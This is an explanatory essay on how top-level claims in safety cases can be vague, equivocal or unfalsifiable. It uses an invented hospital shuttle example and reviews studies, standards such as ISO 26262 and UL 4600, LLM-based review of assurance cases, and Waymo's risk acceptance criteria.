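# Vague, equivocal and unfalsifiable top-level claims in safety cases

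## What a top-level safety claim is and three ways it can fail

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system for a stated purpose, in a stated environment, without too much risk. Engineers and operators write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military equipment, and researchers and developers have begun to write them for AI systems. The argument supports a single conclusion, the top-level claim (or top claim), which is usually that the system is "acceptably safe". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the widely used definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56, under which the argument has to show that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use in a particular setting. The definition for AI systems in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*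 (2026) keeps both the phrase and the tie to a context of operation.

The standard wording includes "acceptably" because absolute safety is unobtainable, as Kelly (2003) explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, so a safety case can only show that a system is safe enough against some notion of tolerable risk. It includes the context because almost anything is dangerous if people use it in the wrong way; Kelly's example is a house-brick. Anyone using this wording must therefore specify how much risk is acceptable and where and how people will use the system. Kelly adds that acceptable safety is rarely completely undefined, since industries have developed codes, requirements and assessment principles that give the phrase a meaning. Railway engineers and inspectors can rely on these, but the makers of a new kind of system have much less to rely on.

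Safety cases grew out of a change in who has to show that something is safe. Under the older approach, the regulator wrote detailed rules and the operator claimed safety by satisfying them. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. Habli and colleagues describe the reasoning that a regulator can set goals, but the people who build and run a system know best how to meet them, especially where technology changes faster than rules. The operator therefore writes the top claim of a safety case, whereas with a rule such as a minimum guard rail height, the regulator has already written the claim that the operator must make true.

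Developers and operators usually write safety cases for regulators, independent assessors, certification authorities and the managers who sign them off. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* that it assesses safety cases in support of its regulatory decisions. Building the argument should also show developers and operators whether they understand their risks, but it does not always do so. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, often found hundreds of pages of analysis with little explanation of how they bore on safety, and he warns that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the work can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, and that critics see no robust evidence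 of how well the approach works as regulation.

### From the top claim down to the evidence

Two notations are commonly used to set out the argument. One of them, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and presents the argument as a diagram. Claims are called "goals", items of evidence "solutions", and the reasoning between one level and the next "strategies". Other boxes hold context, justifications and assumptions (statements deliberately left unsupported). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the standard for the notation, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which contains a worked example about a factory press that is small enough to describe in words.

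The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a named plant. Context boxes point to the documents that describe the press, its operation and the plant. Two strategies support the goal. One is to address every identified operating hazard, and the other is to show compliance with every applicable standard and regulation. The hazard strategy yields three subgoals, each stating that a particular hazard is "sufficiently mitigated". The hazards are the plunger trapping the operator's hands, the drive machinery trapping the operator's hands, and the drive machinery trapping the operator's upper body. Two further claims support the subgoal about hands in the drive machinery. The first is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and the second is that the press halts if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report supports the first claim. The second still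 needs more argument, and the example marks it as unfinished.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the other notation, permits a short list of steps, and *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a presentation from the safety consultancy Adelard, gives five. Decomposition splits a claim into parts; substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing; calculation or proof derives a value; evidence incorporation attaches evidence to the claim it directly supports; and concretion defines some aspect of a claim more precisely. In CAE, the press argument would start with the same top claim and decompose it by hazard, and the inspection report would enter at the bottom by evidence incorporation. The step from "each listed hazard is mitigated" to "the press is safe" would need a side-claim, a separate statement that justifies the inference. Here,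 the side-claim would have to state that the list leaves out no important hazard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits side-claims from its templates for brevity, but warns that a real case would need them in full.

The press example never defines "acceptably safe", and SCSC leaves the term open on purpose. Its guidance says that a goal structure exists to argue the meaning of "safe", that the word "is defined by whatever argument is put forward", and that authors may therefore leave it undefined in the top goal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* is stricter. It says that goals should be single, unambiguous and either true or false, and that the top goal should contain the concepts needed to define it. It also rates "System X is acceptably safe" as weaker than the same sentence with an operating concept attached.

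SCSC is partly right. A box in a diagram has no room for a full criterion, and a reader who follows the press argument down to the cage learns a good deal about what its authors meant. But if the argument is the only source of the definition, the definition cannot show that the argument is incomplete. Suppose a fragment of metal flies out of the press and blinds an operator, and nobody had listed that hazard. If "acceptably safe" meant only that the authors had dealt with the listed hazards and complied with the listed standards, the injury would not count against the top claim, though most people would say that it does.

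### A shuttle service on a hospital campus

In an invented example, a hospital plans to run ten automated shuttles to carry patients, visitors and staff around its campus. Each will run 12 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 10 km/h, so the fleet will run for 43,800 vehicle-hours and cover 438,000 km a year. The hospital's safety team has drafted a safety case with the top-level claim "the shuttle service is acceptably safe".

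The hospital's board will use the top claim to decide whether to open the service, and a regulator will use it to decide whether to accept the case. If a shuttle later injures a patient, an inquiry will compare the claim with what happened and ask whether the hospital was wrong to make it. The board may take the claim to mean that the shuttles are no worse than the minibuses they replace, while the regulator may take it to mean that the hospital has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably could. Both can then approve the claim without agreeing on what it means. The inquiry may establish exactly how the accident happened and still be unable to tell whether the claim was false, because its meaning was never settled.

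### Vague, equivocal and unfalsifiable

A claim is vague when a reader could know every relevant fact and still not know whether the claim is true. An example is the subclaim "the shuttles pass pedestrians at an appropriate speed". A complete log might show a shuttle passing a patient in a wheelchair at 9 km/h with a metre to spare, but the reader still couldn't tell whether that speed was appropriate, because nobody has defined the word. SCSC lists "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely" among words that are essentially meaningless unless defined in verifiable terms. The list does not include "safe" or "acceptable".

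A claim can be unproven without being vague. Take the claim "The shuttles cause fewer than one serious injury per million kilometres", with "serious injury" properly defined. Nobody can know on opening day whether it is true, and the service would need more than two years just to cover a million kilometres. The claim is not vague, though, because everyone knows what sort of record would support it.

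Equivocation occurs when a word has one sense in a supporting claim and another in the claim above it, so that the inference seems to hold when it does not. Suppose the hospital's trial report states that the shuttles had no collisions in 1,000 hours, and defines a collision as contact that injures someone. The safety case concludes that the shuttles run without collisions, but uses the definition in the hospital's operating rules, which count any contact with a person or object. If a shuttle scraped a bollard during the trial without injuring anyone, the report would be true but the safety case's conclusion would be false.

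SCSC describes the same shift in meaning with the word "software". Near the top of a case it may mean a whole embedded system, and further down only the application software, so the argument doesn't support the claim for the operating system. SCSC also discusses plain ambiguity, where a word has two meanings. For example, a light that flashes "momentarily" flashes briefly to a British reader and soon to an American one. An ambiguous word doesn't harm the logic if everyone keeps to the same meaning, but it becomes equivocal when the argument needs both.

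An unfalsifiable claim is compatible with every possible observation. Suppose the shuttle team writes that "the shuttles injure nobody while they are within their operating conditions". If the operating conditions are a fixed list (dry road, daylight, speed below 15 km/h), a single injury under those conditions would refute the claim. But if the safety case defines the operating conditions as those in which the shuttles injure nobody, then any injury implies that the shuttle was outside them, and no injury can refute the claim.

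A claim can be hard to test without being unfalsifiable. If the hospital claimed fewer than one death per 100 million kilometres, its shuttles would need some 228 years to cover that distance once. But if the claim were true, the chance of a death in the first year would be less than half of one per cent, so an early death would be strong evidence against it. "Indefeasible" can also be mistaken for "unfalsifiable". In the Assurance 2.0 method that Stroud presents, it describes confidence so well grounded that no credible doubt or new evidence would change the decision. A team earns that confidence by looking hard for contrary evidence, which cannot exist for an unfalsifiable claim.

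The examples also show that a claim or argument can have one of these defects without the others. The claim about appropriate speed is vague, but "appropriate" keeps one sense and the claim can be refuted, since a shuttle doing 40 km/h past the hospital entrance would falsify it on anybody's reading. The collision argument is equivocal, but both of its definitions are exact and evidence could refute either statement. The claim about operating conditions is circular and so unfalsifiable, but it is neither vague nor equivocal, because the facts of a journey and the definition always settle in the same way whether the shuttle was inside its conditions.

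The three failures also undermine a safety case in different ways. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which Stroud quotes, requires that the premises of an argument be propositions, each either true or false, and that in a valid argument true premises guarantee the conclusion. A vague sentence fails the first requirement. Equivocation violates the second, because the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. The circular claim about the shuttles meets both requirements, and even follows from its own definition, but the hospital's board would learn nothing from it because it would be true whether the service hurt nobody or hurt somebody every week.

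The draft top claim, "the shuttle service is acceptably safe", is vague. Suppose that after a year nobody has died, but three passengers have fallen when a shuttle braked hard, and one of them broke a wrist. The claim is not precise enough to determine whether that record supports it. It is not equivocal by itself, but the team could easily make it so by supporting it with evidence about the vehicles alone, leaving out the ramps, the boarding points and the staff who help people on. Nor is it strictly unfalsifiable, because a death every month would refute it on any reading. But no record that a hospital might realistically see would force the team to withdraw it, so in practice its vagueness protects it from refutation about as well as unfalsifiability would.

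Adding a number can remove the vagueness from the claim but still leave room for equivocation. If the claim becomes "fewer than one serious injury per million kilometres", the team may count only hospital admissions in the trial data while the board assumes that every broken wrist counts.

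## Checking a top claim for missing parts

Reviewers can judge the words in a top claim more easily than they can notice which ones are missing. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that, in safety arguments as a whole, reviewers find it harder to identify omissions than to assess what an author has presented, and that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. One edition of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case* requires an assurance case (the general term for such an argument, about safety or another property) to contain a top-level claim, an argument and evidence, but sets no requirements on their quality. The hospital's draft, "the shuttle service is acceptably safe", would count as a top-level claim under that wording. A reviewer therefore needs a list of necessary parts to compare the claim with.

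### Seven questions

Advice on what a top claim depends on is spread over several guidance documents. Put together, it comes down to seven questions:

1. Which system is this, in which version, and where are its boundaries?
2. What does "safe" cover: which harms, and to whom?
3. In what environment, and with which users?
4. For how long?
5. How much risk is acceptable?
6. How confident must the authors be?
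7. What decision will people base on the claim?

The reviewer should answer these questions from the top claim and its attached definitions, without reading the argument underneath. If the reviewer has to guess, or finds two reasonable answers, a part is missing. The author then adds it to the claim or to a GSN context statement, and the reviewer checks that nothing lower down contradicts it. This check matters because, as SCSC explains, context attached to a goal also applies to every goal supporting that goal, so authors don't restate it further down and a reader may not notice when they depart from it.

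Identifying the system takes more than a name. Kelly wants the safety case to make clear which version it is about and, if the system belongs to a larger set of systems, which boundaries and interfaces it covers. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that one system may be safe only while another is in a certain configuration. Grammar can also obscure the subject. SCSC's example is "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", which has at least five correct readings. Some are about a set of requirements, and another is about the work of developing them.

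A claim that a system is "safe" needs to list the harms it covers and the people who might suffer them. Kelly asks authors to identify specific inclusions and exclusions, and gives sabotage as an example. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, describes authors who use "safety", "reliability" and "dependability" interchangeably. A shuttle that stops whenever its sensor readings are uncertain is unreliable, but it may hurt nobody unless its passenger is on the way to urgent treatment, so the hospital has to decide whether harm from delay counts. Authors also sometimes replace the property with a means of achieving it, which SCSC calls "jumping ahead". Its example is a top claim that interlocks have been fitted to machinery, when the reader needs to know whether the risk has gone down.

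No claim has "universal validity", according to SCSC. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* illustrates this with the claim "Our system is explainable to users". The users could be healthcare professionals who triage patients in a hospital, or patients who use the system remotely through a smartphone app. An explanation in clinical language might make the claim true for the professionals but false for the patients.

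Kelly also asks for the expected lifetime of the system and of the argument about it. That lifetime can end on a date or with an event, so a claim might hold only until the next software update. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends that authors state the limits of a case's validity and update the case when the design, use or state of knowledge changes.

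The same guidance lists acceptability criteria for a system's performance and for the confidence in that performance, and calls for a justification of both. Performance and confidence are easy to confuse. If the hospital wrote that a serious injury is "very unlikely", a reader could not tell whether the team meant that the injury rate is low or that the team is fairly sure there will be no injury at all. The reader also could not tell how low the rate is or how sure the team is.

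The decision belongs on the list because authors can always narrow the other answers until the claim is easy to prove. SCSC gives the example of a system that is "safe on Tuesdays", which may not be enough to approve its operation. It also mentions the claim that "some hazards have been identified", which is true but of little use. Yuan and colleagues point out that a safe system is safe under a given condition, but showing that it is safe under that condition does not show that it is safe. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the claim's conditions cover everything the decision would allow.

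### The shuttle claim, line by line

The claim "the shuttle service is acceptably safe" does not fully answer any of the questions in the table. The right-hand column gives one set of answers that the hospital's team might choose.

| Question | What a reader learns from the draft | What the team adds |
|---|---|---|
| System | "The shuttle service", which could mean the vehicles or the whole operation | Ten shuttles on driving software 4.2, with their ramps, stops and attendants |
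| Property | "Safe", with no harms listed | Fractures and injuries that lead to hospital admission, to anyone on campus, including falls on board; deliberate attacks excluded |
| Environment and users | Nothing | The marked campus route, at up to 15 km/h, in any weather in which the service runs; passengers include wheelchair users and patients travelling alone |
| Duration | Nothing | Twelve months, or until the driving software changes |
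| Criterion | "Acceptably" | Fewer than one such injury per million kilometres |
| Confidence | Nothing | 95 per cent |
| Decision | Nothing | Whether to open the service to the public |

The top claim can now read: "For twelve months, or until its driving software changes, the shuttle service will cause fewer than one serious injury per million kilometres on the campus route." The remaining details go in context statements. The check establishes that the claim states a limit, but not whether that limit is the right one.

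The hospital's first-year record of three falls and one broken wrist could not settle whether the draft claim was true. Under the new wording, that record counts as one serious injury in 438,000 km, or about 2.3 per million km. This is evidence against the claim but does not refute it, because shuttles that exactly met the limit would still have about a 35 per cent chance of causing at least one serious injury in a year. A second broken wrist would be stronger evidence against it.

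Adding a confidence level also shows the team how little its trial proved. The trial lasted 1,000 hours, or about 10,000 km at the shuttles' average speed. Even if the shuttles caused 100 serious injuries per million kilometres, a hundred times the limit, a trial that short would have more than a one-in-three chance of ending without one. The team cannot claim 95 per cent confidence from the trial alone. It needs other evidence, or it has to tell the board that its confidence is lower.

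Asking about the decision reveals a different mistake. Suppose the team had tested the shuttles only on dry roads in daylight and had written those conditions into the claim. The claim might be well supported, but the service is to run 12 hours a day, every day of the year, which in many places means driving in rain and on dark winter afternoons. The board would be approving journeys that the claim did not cover.

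Authors sometimes put assumptions in context statements. SCSC criticises a diagram that lists a system's lack of common-mode failures (single causes that disable several components at once) as context when it should be an assumption. In the shuttle case, "the marked route" only defines where the claim applies, but "Delivery vans keep off the marked route" is an assumption that may turn out to be false. If the team files it under context, a reviewer may take it for part of the claim's meaning and never ask who keeps the vans away.

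### Can a general top claim stay general?

Many safety engineers would object that the top claim does not need to include all these parts. SCSC warns against the "essay in the box", in which authors pack several claims and a summary of the argument into a single element of a diagram, and advises them to keep the text brief. On this view, "acceptably safe" is a harmless placeholder that the context and subclaims fill in.

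In Kelly's example of a car braking system, the top claim is general, but the diagram shows that the authors must define the braking system and its "normal operation". Three lines of argument support the claim: the authors have dealt with the hazards, the system complies with the standards, and it is safer than existing systems. Each needs further definitions. The argument from hazards needs criteria for risk, and Kelly notes that the comparison with existing systems needs a baseline first. The authors will probably also have to define "best practice", which appears in the argument about standards.

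The Alan Turing Institute argues more directly for brevity. It wants the top claim, which it calls a "goal claim", to be succinct and accessible so that it gives the argument a clear aim, but concedes that this comes "at the cost of specificity". For the claim that a system's outputs are explainable to users, it lists questions that the wording leaves open, such as whether the users are experts or lay people and how the developers have checked the explanations. More detailed "property claims" help to answer these questions, for example that the model is interpretable, that staff have been trained to explain its outputs, and that there is clear documentation.

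The same difficulty arose with the factory press. If the three property claims simply defined "explainable", nobody could object that a system satisfying them isn't explainable because users still fail to understand its outputs. But the institute observes that finding a necessary and sufficient set of property claims can be challenging, which is only true if "explainable" already means something apart from the set.

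The placeholder defence therefore holds when the definition comes from outside the argument. A general top claim does no harm if an attached context statement points to a fixed account of the system, the harms, the conditions and the criterion, and if the authors use that account unchanged throughout the argument. A reviewer can then show if the argument falls short of the definition. In CAE, authors can use concretion to give the definition its own visible step.

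The defence fails when people read the claim without its context. The hospital's board may read only a summary, and the press release may contain just the top claim. Someone who reads "the shuttle service is acceptably safe" in either place can't tell that deliberate attacks are excluded, or that the claim lapses with the next software update.

The timing of a change to the top claim also matters. In the institute's example, the team starts with a claim about the system's outputs, then widens it to cover the whole system after realising that explainability depends on more than individual outputs. Such changes are a normal part of drafting, and here the team has to show more to support the revised claim. A change that narrows the claim after disappointing results needs much closer scrutiny.

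### Two reviewers and three real safety cases

Kelly and the Alan Turing Institute describe how authors should fill in a general claim, but reviewers have found unclear language in real safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues set out to test their suspicion that faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately, highlighted reasoning they believed was faulty and noted why. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which passages were fallacious.

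One case supported a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. Another was an argument that a clay formation in Switzerland was suitable for storing radioactive waste. The third was a preliminary study of whether a single safety case could cover the airspace of all the member states of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The table gives the number of passages that the reviewers marked for "fallacious use of language" and the total for all kinds of fallacy.

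| Safety case | What they reviewed | Language: reviewer A | Language: reviewer B | Language: combined | All fallacies: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 2 | 2 | 4 | 29 |
| Swiss waste repository | 22 pages of text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

Faults of language account for 10 of the 45 fallacies. The most common problem in the vertical separation case was evidence that did not bear on the claim it was supposed to support, which made up 16 of the 29 fallacies there. But the whole-airspace study had six language faults in two pages. Its two alternative arguments shared the top goal "the airspace is safe", although the study proposed them as arguments for preserving the current level of safety. A reader of the goal alone would not learn that the criterion was "as safe as now". Greenwell and colleagues do not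 print the six passages, so we cannot tell whether the top goal was one of them.

The Swiss case, which both reviewers found the most compelling, argued that the clay was stable enough for the repository to meet its safety requirements for at least the next ten million years. That claim includes a duration and refers to a criterion. The reviewers found no language faults in the Swiss case, but this can't be attributed to the claim's wording, because they read that case as text and read only the GSN diagrams in the two aviation cases. The prose around those diagrams may have defined some of the terms that looked unclear.

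In the vertical separation case, the two reviewers each marked two ambiguous passages, with no overlap. Greenwell and colleagues take this to suggest that the reviewers had trouble agreeing on which language was ambiguous. But all four passages remained after the reviewers had discussed each other's notes, so each seems to have accepted the ambiguities the other had found. They may instead have had trouble noticing ambiguities, which fits the result at least as well. In either case, two people should answer the seven questions separately and compare their answers before the author replies.

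The numbers are too small to measure how often reviewers miss ambiguity. If the diagrams had contained four ambiguous passages and each reviewer had picked two at random, there would have been a 17 per cent chance that they picked entirely different ones. With ten such passages, the chance would have been 62 per cent. The lack of overlap therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that there was more ambiguity than either reviewer found. The totals in the whole-airspace study suggest the opposite, since they imply that reviewer B marked both passages that reviewer A marked.

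The study has other limits. It used two reviewers to find more fallacies, not to test whether they agreed. Both reviewers co-wrote the study, and one had more background in logic than the other. Two of the three cases were preliminary. The study shows that publicly available safety cases for serious systems can contain unclear language, and that one careful reader may miss some of it. It cannot show how common the problem is across safety cases, or whether it has ever led to an accident.

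Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies likely to occur in safety arguments. Five of them are linguistic: ambiguity, equivocation, suppressed quantification, vacuous explanation and vagueness. They leave the definitions to a separate document, but the terms have fairly standard meanings in logic. The earlier shuttle examples of "collisions" and "appropriate speed" illustrated equivocation and vagueness. A whole sentence can be ambiguous, as well as a single word. In "the attendants check the shuttles with sensors", the sensors may belong to the attendants or to the shuttles. Suppressed quantification leaves out how many or how often. "The shuttles stop for pedestrians" could mean every pedestrian or most of them. A vacuous explanation restates what it is supposed to explain, as in "the shuttles avoid collisions because of their collision-avoidance capability".

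The counts in the three cases cannot be divided among these five, because the reviewers used a single category for fallacious language and the list came later. Circular definitions, which make a claim trivially true, are listed separately, under circular reasoning.

### Automated review

A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so it would help if software could do some of the checking. Yuan and colleagues proposed translating each claim into predicate logic, a formal language in which a statement has fixed slots. Their vocabulary, built from the same whole-airspace study that Greenwell and colleagues had reviewed, gives "safe" two slots, one for an object and one for a condition, and treats "reliable" as a separate term that cannot replace it. Anyone who translated "the airspace is safe" would find the condition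 slot empty, although several of the proposal's own examples also omit the condition.

A slot can be filled with a poor answer. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a system that is safe on the condition that "hazards are avoided". Almost no accident could refute a claim like that, since the accident would show that someone had failed to avoid a hazard. Translation also relies on a person to interpret the original sentence, and if the sentence is ambiguous, the translator may choose one reading without noticing another. The proposal explains how software could detect such fallacies but does not test whether it would.

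Language models can read the original wording, so they avoid the translation step. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review published assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They selected cases that people had written in GSN and converted the diagrams into structured text. The models rated each case from 1 (no change needed) to 5 (totally flawed) on four criteria from the GSN standard, one of which is whether the argument is expressed completely, unambiguously and understandably. With the more elaborate prompts, they also had to list and describe the problems and suggest a remedy for each.

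DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can assist human reviewers effectively but cannot yet replace them, because they sometimes invent problems and tend to write reviews too generic to help the people developing the case. Generic advice is a particular risk with vague claims, because a comment such as "Define 'acceptably safe' more precisely" applies to almost any safety case. A useful comment on the shuttle draft would point out that the trial covered the vehicles but not the ramps.

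The experiment also does not show how well a model detects ambiguity. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but did not count how many ambiguous passages a model found or missed. Counting them would require an answer key, which would be hard to write because, as the vertical separation case shows, two careful readers can mark entirely different passages. Experimenters could instead plant ambiguities in known places and compare models with human reviewers on the same texts. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues planned similar controlled trials, in which students and professional engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set, with and without the list of fallacies.

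## Saying what risk is acceptable when a standard asks for "absence of unreasonable risk"

The revised shuttle claim sets a limit of one serious injury per million kilometres, but the hospital's team has not explained why it chose one rather than ten or a tenth. Road vehicle engineers would normally look for guidance in their industry's safety standards, which define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Regulators and developers of self-driving cars have adopted this phrase. A team that uses it as an acceptability criterion must still decide which risks are unreasonable, and the standards give little help with that.

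### Where the definitions stop

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Koopman and Widen summarize its definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury to people. Unreasonable risk is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

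The standard does not specify which moral concepts are valid or who decides. On the hospital campus, a patients' group might think it wrong to expose frail people to any avoidable risk of fracture, while the regulator might accept the injury rate of an ordinary minibus. Both are moral views that people in the society hold. Someone who knew the shuttles' exact injury rate would still not know whether the risk was unreasonable, so the claim is vague.

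ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but its specification is incomplete or its sensors are limited. If a shuttle mistakes a plastic bag for a child, brakes hard and throws a passenger to the floor, nothing has malfunctioned, so the injury falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. But ISO 21448 keeps ISO 26262's definitions of safety and risk, so its chain of definitions ends at the same point.

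The standard does add the idea of a risk acceptance criterion, which *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes as representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. The criterion can be a number, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, or a qualitative condition. This is progress, because the developer has to write the criterion down. But Wagner and Carlan also note that what counts as unreasonable depends on the organisation's "risk appetite", which is a very different standard from a society's moral concepts. If a company sets its threshold by its own risk appetite but readers assume that "absence of unreasonable risk" refers to society's moral concepts, the claim is equivocal.

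*Risk Management Core* (2023), which builds a formal vocabulary of risk for automated driving, treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms, so claiming that a risk is reasonable because it is tolerable is circular.

### Why integrity levels do not supply the number

Under ISO 26262, developers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. They base it on how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or someone else could control it. The level determines how rigorously they must design and test the parts that guard against the hazard, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

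One hazard is that a shuttle's brakes could come on at full force for no reason. Exposure is high because the shuttles carry passengers all day, and a standing patient can do almost nothing to control the event. If the team rates the likely injuries as light or moderate, the hazard gets level B. If it rates them as severe, the hazard gets level C, which requires stricter methods of design and verification. Neither level specifies how many passengers may fall per million kilometres.

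The standard works this way because much of the danger comes from errors in specifications and software, and nobody can calculate the rate of those errors in advance. It therefore requires more careful work as a substitute for measuring the result. ISO 26262 includes some target rates, such as fewer than one failure per 100 million hours at level D, but these apply to random hardware faults, not accidents.

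Koopman and Widen also point out that the rating for control assumes a person who can take over, so it is awkward for driverless vehicles. They add that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require calculating the total risk from all hazards. If the shuttles had 50 independent hazards and each caused one serious injury per 40 million kilometres, every hazard might look negligible, but the fleet would cause 1.25 serious injuries per million kilometres and exceed its limit.

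### Other standards and laws

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends adding up the risks, and it counts damage to property and the environment and injury to animals as losses. But its definitions, as Koopman and Widen summarize them, are circular. "Safe" means having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case. The hospital could set the acceptable risk at one serious injury per million kilometres or a hundred, and either would fit the definition. The author of the safety case must at least state a level that a reviewer can dispute, which ISO 26262 does not require.

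US vehicle safety law uses almost the same phrase as the ISO standards but applies it differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts when it finds that a vehicle breaches a federal standard or has a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency looks for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of losses, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall risk against that of human drivers.

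A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, illustrates how narrow a defect can be. Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* that an unoccupied robotaxi drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April 2026. Four days later, Waymo began a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The danger of losing control in floodwater was enough for a recall, and nobody had to show that the fleet crashed more often than human drivers.

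That approach is of limited use to a hospital board deciding whether to open a service, because it mostly identifies unreasonable risks after vehicles are on the road. US officials are trying to make some of these judgements earlier. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave.

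European regulators have gone further in defining the term. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both treat a risk as unreasonable if the overall level is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This replaces society's moral concepts with a comparison that an engineer could try to measure, although neither regulation defines "safety" or "risk" or lists which harms count.

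Nolte and colleagues also found that German rules set several risk standards at once. One provision requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Another allows operation if the vehicle does not significantly endanger people beyond the risk typical of local traffic. A third calls for test cases that can show greater safety than human driving. A shuttle exactly as safe as a human driver would meet the second standard but not the other two, if officials read them literally.

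Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act covers high-risk systems in general and leaves most rules for road vehicles to vehicle law. Article 9 does not set a threshold or specify who judges, and in practice the provider judges first. But the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand, so it can still choose a lenient threshold, but not after seeing the results.

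### How Waymo fills the gap

Waymo has published more than most developers about how it decides that a risk is not unreasonable. Its method goes back to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into twelve acceptance criteria, which also form the main branches of Waymo's safety case.

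| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | When the result is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | The analyses are complete and the resulting safety requirements are in place |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Staff analyse, mitigate or escalate substantial risks |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its requirements | Requirements pass, and staff track failures above "very low" risk |
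| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users cause | Scores reach a minimum against a model of a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | The rate compares well enough with an adjusted human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded vehicles | Rates meet targets |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Scores and event rates meet targets |
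| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and others | A qualitative review finds that performance matches targets |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury | Coverage and predicted performance are good enough |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome | Staff have resolved every bug in scope |
| Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements | Staff review risks above "very low" and resolve them on time |
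| Field safety | New risks that appear in operation | Monitoring works, and staff can suspend the service |

The process starts with a particular combination of vehicle, software, locations and fleet size. Before each round of evaluation, the specialist in charge of each method proposes targets, a steering committee of senior managers reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them. The specialists then report how the new release performed, the committee recommends a decision, and the board makes it. Besides approving or rejecting the release, the board can cap the mileage, exclude conditions such as dense fog, or introduce the release gradually. Staff monitor the fleet afterward to see whether its performance matches the predictions.

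The best feature of the process is that it fixes the targets in advance, which makes it harder to relax a standard after a disappointing result. The company can tell internally whether it has missed each target, but the twelve results do not add up to one figure. Favarò and colleagues think the risks cannot yet be fully totalled in numbers, so the board combines the results by judgement. A single failing indicator seldom decides whether to deploy, although single events have blocked deployments.

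Outsiders know much less, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets. In the criterion for high-severity scenarios, they print "X%" in place of a threshold. They argue that industry and regulators must agree on which measures to use before agreeing on minimum levels. They also say that the twelve criteria are not sufficient by themselves. A reader can therefore learn which topics Waymo examines, but not what result would make it conclude that the risk was unreasonable.

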